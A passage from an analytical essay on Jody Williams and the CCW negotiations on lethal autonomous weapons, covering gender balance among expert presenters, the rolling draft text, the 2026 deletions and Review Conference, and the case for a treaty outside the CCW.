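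It is hard to say whether Williams's bluntness helped. Governments noticed how campaigners described them. In 2014 China objected when an NGO called it "hesitant" about the mandate, and insisted that it had "vigorously contributed". Under the consensus rule, a government that takes offence can block a decision, which is a reason for tact. But Williams was also speaking to newspapers and voters, who had less use for diplomatic phrasing.

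### The all-male panels

All 18 expert presenters at the first meeting, in May 2014, were men, and Wareham records that Williams objected to this too. Norway said in the opening debate that it was disappointed and that women "can make a valuable contribution to peace and security". Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator and one of the 18, later called for the talks to include women and people from the Global South.

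Williams told the story that June in a *Foreign Policy* article, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted. She wrote that several men from the campaign had heard privately that "there were no suitable women to fill the slots". Officials also suggested that campaigners should be pleased that at least one woman was moderating a panel. (There were two, the ambassadors of Mali and Sierra Leone.) Williams pointed out that the Security Council's Resolution 1325 urges governments to include more women at every level of decision-making on conflict, and that the campaign had achieved gender balance at its own side events on the same topics. Williams (2015), in *Women, Weapons, Peace and Security*, later argued more broadly that debates about disarmament should present women as agents of change instead of weak and powerless victims.

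Women from the campaign's delegation met on 14 May to discuss the all-male panels. The NGO Article 36 started a list of men who promised not to speak on such panels, and by Williams's account more than three dozen signed within days. In January 2015 campaigners met the next chair, Michael Biontino of Germany, and gave him an eight-page binder of women experts.

Ten of the 30 presenters that April were women. The names in Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers match this count, and only one panel was still all male. Three of the ten, Maya Brehm, Bonnie Docherty and Heather Roff, came from the campaign's member groups, so the change also gave the campaign more presenters. For 2016, Wareham gives 12 women out of 34 presenters, or 35%. Elsewhere in the same report she puts the share at 42%, which does not match those figures.

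The timing suggests that the protests worked, since a change from none to a third in a single year is unlikely to be chance. It is much harder to say how much of the change was due to Williams. The Norwegian government also objected, and the campaign as a whole produced the binder, which removed the excuse that there were no suitable women. Biontino may also have wanted a better balance anyway, and nothing in Wareham's reports shows why he chose the speakers he did. Williams clearly raised the matter in the room and then publicised it in a magazine that diplomats read. Her request was also easier to meet than one for a ban or a GGE, because the chair could invite more women without first getting every government to agree.

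## What the talks produced and how she judged them

Williams asked for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in April 2015, but states did not convene one until November 2017. On 13 November 2015 they agreed only to a third informal meeting, with nearly the same mandate as before. The decision "lacks ambition", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More talks in 2016 but little ambition* (2015). The campaign had wanted a formal process with two to four weeks of work.

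Earlier that day the chair had asked the campaign's representatives to leave an informal consultation on the plans for 2016, because Britain objected to their presence. No other state backed Britain, but the campaigners still had to go.

In April 2016 states recommended that the Review Conference consider setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and the conference created one that December. Williams had asked for a formal group, but this one had no mandate to negotiate a ban.

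### From principles to a draft

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but they are not binding and contain no prohibitions. States have reconvened the group every year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, but the Review Conference of December 2021 did not open negotiations. It decided that the group should "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

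The next mandate, from November 2023, was more specific. It called for "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025) but left open whether the instrument would be binding. In 2024 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on.

The CCW's annual meetings were going badly in the same period. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so states met informally. According to Reaching Critical Will, the 2025 meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

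### How many states wanted a ban

The campaign counted five states in favour of a ban in May 2014 and 14 by April 2016. Williams gave the figure as 30 in her undated article for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. She probably wrote it between 2019, the latest year she mentions, and the failed Review Conference of December 2021, which she does not mention even though it would have been excellent evidence for her argument.

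More recent counts are much higher, but they measure something else:

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | A pre-emptive ban |
| April 2016 | 14 | A pre-emptive ban |
| Probably 2019–2021 | 30 | A ban |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiations on the basis of the same text |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

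The figure for September 2025 comes from a joint statement by 42 states at the GGE, reported in Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The two figures for 2026 come from the campaign itself, which now calls itself Stop Killer Robots. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among the 70 or more states ready to negotiate. The last figure is from its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

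The table does not show growth from 5 to 98, because a government can want a binding treaty that regulates autonomous weapons without wanting to ban them, and the text that so many states were ready to negotiate on does not ban them.

### What the rolling text would prohibit and require

The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It would prohibit states from using such a system in three situations:

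- The weapon is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with the law of war for some other reason.
- Its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.
- They direct it at civilians or civilian objects.

States would also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures.

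All other weapons would still be allowed, under conditions. The main one is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the campaign's "control" with the "judgment" that American diplomats preferred. To achieve it, states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and have a human assess the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, for example by learning during the mission, without human intervention. Its users should be able to switch it off in time or rely on a mechanism that disables it.

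The draft also calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In 2015, Williams had worried that the CCW would deal only with reviews and transparency. Those two subjects take up a modest part of this draft, and the exchange of information between states is voluntary.

The text is still far from what she asked for. Under it, a weapon that picked out enemy soldiers and killed them with no one approving each attack could be lawful, provided it met the conditions. Williams objected to such a weapon however well it performed. The ICRC (2026) wanted any binding instrument to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would have met much of her objection.

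### The deletions of September 2026

WILPF reported that Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" at the March 2026 session. Much the same happened at the final session, which ended on 4 September.

The Washington Post later reported on that last day, citing three people with knowledge of the talks and documents it had seen. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed the story for China's Xinhua news agency. With the cameras off and the NGOs out of the room, American and Russian diplomats got the group to delete requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations could not keep up with the changes.

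Some of the deleted language resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which the US government was revising at the time. The United States was therefore resisting in international talks some of what its own policy still required.

Austria's public remarks support the Post's account without naming anyone. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the Austrian delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch nonetheless called the report "a monumental result". He had some reason to, since in 2026 the group agreed for the first time on a full set of elements, including a description of the weapons.

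Whether a system fits that description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript of the last evening, In den Bosch explained that if the people planning an attack identify a particular enemy formation themselves, the weapon they send against it can fall outside the description. If they give the system only a class of targets, such as tanks, and it determines which objects to attack, it falls inside.

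The prohibitions fared worse. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the ICRC judged that the group had only confirmed general principles of the law of war. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

Some governments did not want even these elements to lead to a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus but said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that the weapons had "big advantages" for reducing harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria, by contrast, concluded that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing and that the elements should now become the basis for negotiations.

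### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several incompatible proposals on the table. The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year and thought that states should resolve the remaining disputes while negotiating it. 日本時事新聞 compared these proposals, and a third in a conference document, with the final decision:

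| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference document | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

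The most detailed account of how states got there is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and had to rely partly on what delegates said in the corridors. On his account the conference went as follows:

1. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda.
2. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
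3. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of that proposal were in square brackets, the sign that states have not agreed on them.
4. On Friday afternoon a new draft spoke of a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.
5. Overnight the majority made one concession after another. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both.
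6. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the diplomats came out an hour later and announced the result. It also confirms that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The official document names no objectors, so the claim that Russia had a part in the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" relies on Løvold's account. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces a report that names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a ban.

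Under the decision, the GGE will draft an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. It will also recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group must agree on both by consensus, so a government that opposes binding rules can object again in 2028. The next session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

Opinions of the outcome differed. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole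 van Rooijen, said in the press release of 21 November that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

The Swiss have a point, because the group could only list elements of an instrument under the old mandate and will now write the instrument. But Williams's colleagues had asked in May 2014 for a group that would work towards negotiating a ban. Twelve and a half years later, the CCW had still not agreed to negotiate anything on autonomous weapons.

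### Her verdict and the case for leaving the CCW

Williams had given up on the CCW long before this. In the Georgetown article she mainly blamed the consensus rule, because "a single country opposed to a treaty could stop negotiations before they even start". She concluded that countries would never deal with the weapons meaningfully by consensus. She wrote that the treaty "will end up being negotiated outside of the UN" unless the CCW "dramatically changes course". In the meantime she suggested moratoriums and national bans, which a government can adopt without other countries' agreement.

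If Løvold is right about the night of 20 November, Williams's diagnosis was accurate. It is too early to judge her forecast, since nobody has begun negotiating a treaty elsewhere either.

The usual objection to leaving is that a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the states that matter. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument for Japan. North Korea, Russia and Japan's ally the United States voted against a recent UN resolution calling for negotiations, and China abstained. If these countries stayed out of a treaty, Japan would take on obligations while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

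This is a serious objection, but it applies to a CCW protocol too. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and as of May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the ban on blinding lasers. Russia could let the others negotiate and then refuse to ratify. Consensus produces a text that the military powers have already accepted, which makes them more likely to join, but the events of September show how much the other states may have to give up to get it.

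The best reply to the objection is that a treaty can influence governments that never sign it. According to 虎嗅网's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), a Chinese commentary, a disarmament adviser at the ICRC cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as examples. The adviser argued that once such a norm exists, even states outside the treaty hesitate to violate it. Williams knows the landmine case best. States also negotiated that ban outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

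Turkey's statement in September suggests that governments take seriously the influence such texts can have on outsiders. Turkey put on record that its acceptance of the elements did not mean that they reflected customary law, which can bind a state regardless of which treaties it has signed.

The landmine treaty is a weaker example than it used to be, though. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. They feared Russia, which had never joined, so their decision to leave supports the objection.

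The UN General Assembly is another route, and it decides by vote. In resolution 80/57 it asked the CCW's members to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee went further, voting 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions to call on them to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

Both resolutions send the work back to Geneva, where Russia and the United States could each block it alone. The Assembly could instead convene a treaty conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. That would not strictly fulfil Williams's forecast, because she wrote "outside of the UN", not just outside the CCW. She may have had the landmine negotiations in mind.

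### Weapons already in use

While states argued over the mandate, the weapons became less hypothetical. According to activists cited by ABC News, armies have deployed drones that can strike targets independently in some instances, but not widely. Campaigners have an interest in making the danger sound close, so their admission that use is not yet widespread is fairly credible. NPR describes the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them remotely "for now".

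If the activists are right, it is too late for a strictly pre-emptive ban, one agreed before anyone has used the weapons. States could still ban autonomous weapons before most armies depend on them, but the comparison with blinding lasers becomes harder to defend. Williams argued in 2015 that no army needed the weapons because no rival had them, and each deployment weakens that argument.

Autonomous weapons may also be harder to contain than lasers were. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some of them. A treaty between governments would do little to stop that directly, although it could restrict what their arms industries make and sell.

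None of this makes Williams's moral objection stronger or weaker than it was before the first deployment. States can also ban a weapon they already have. Armies had been laying anti-personnel mines for decades when Williams campaigned against them, and most governments still gave them up. But the landmine campaign could point to a great many victims, while the case for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons was that states should act before there were any.
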